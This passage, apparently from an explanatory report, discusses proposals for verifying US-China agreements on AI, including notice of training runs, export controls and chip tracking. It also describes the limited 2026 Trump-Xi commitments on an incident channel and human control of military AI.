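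If China were certain to cheat, no agreement in the first table would be worth signing, however good the monitoring, because the best possible outcome would be to catch the violation and return to the situation before the agreement. But whether a state cheats depends partly on how likely it is to be caught and what it would then lose. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the other powers knew about those and chose not to act, so the example shows the danger of a weak response more than that of partial verification. Their point about courts is stronger. China can rely to some extent on American judges, journalists and whistleblowers to expose American cheating. The United States has no equivalent in China, so it would have good reason to insist on physical checks.

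They also call it a "category error" to treat AI as weapons that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing attack, and inspectors would find no change in any inventory. They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their article, from a conversation with one of them. The objection is very strong against a treaty limiting how people use AI. It is weaker against an agreement to give notice of large training runs, because monitors would have to measure computation but not judge what a model is for. A pace limit is somewhere in between, because monitors would have to know which models were doing AI research.

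Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools rather than pursue a treaty. They admit that current enforcement has gaps, and cite Singapore's case against three men accused of misrepresenting where servers with Nvidia chips were going. To close those gaps, officials would have to track chips and check who was using them, which is also much of what a verification system needs. Washington could build that capacity for export controls and decide later whether to use it for an agreement.

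Trump rejected a slowdown after the September summit, saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to CBS News. A notice agreement would not require him to accept a slowdown, but it would require him to share information, which he has also refused to do.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

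The two leaders agreed on much less than any of these proposals. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from the White House's official account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passage contains two commitments, neither of which involves verification. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

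They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the Chinese summary quoted a more general statement by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and the White House had not yet published its own summary. Bessent didn't mention any way to check the promise, which would be very hard to do because a missile launched by software looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer.

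Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Three days before the meeting, his government tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the prospects for talks on AI safety had probably worsened since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

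The incident channel is the closest of these commitments to Daley's proposal. It can work without inspectors because each government will decide what to report, and both have an interest in explaining an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. To turn it into a notice agreement, the two governments would also have to report planned training runs and let each other check that none were left out.
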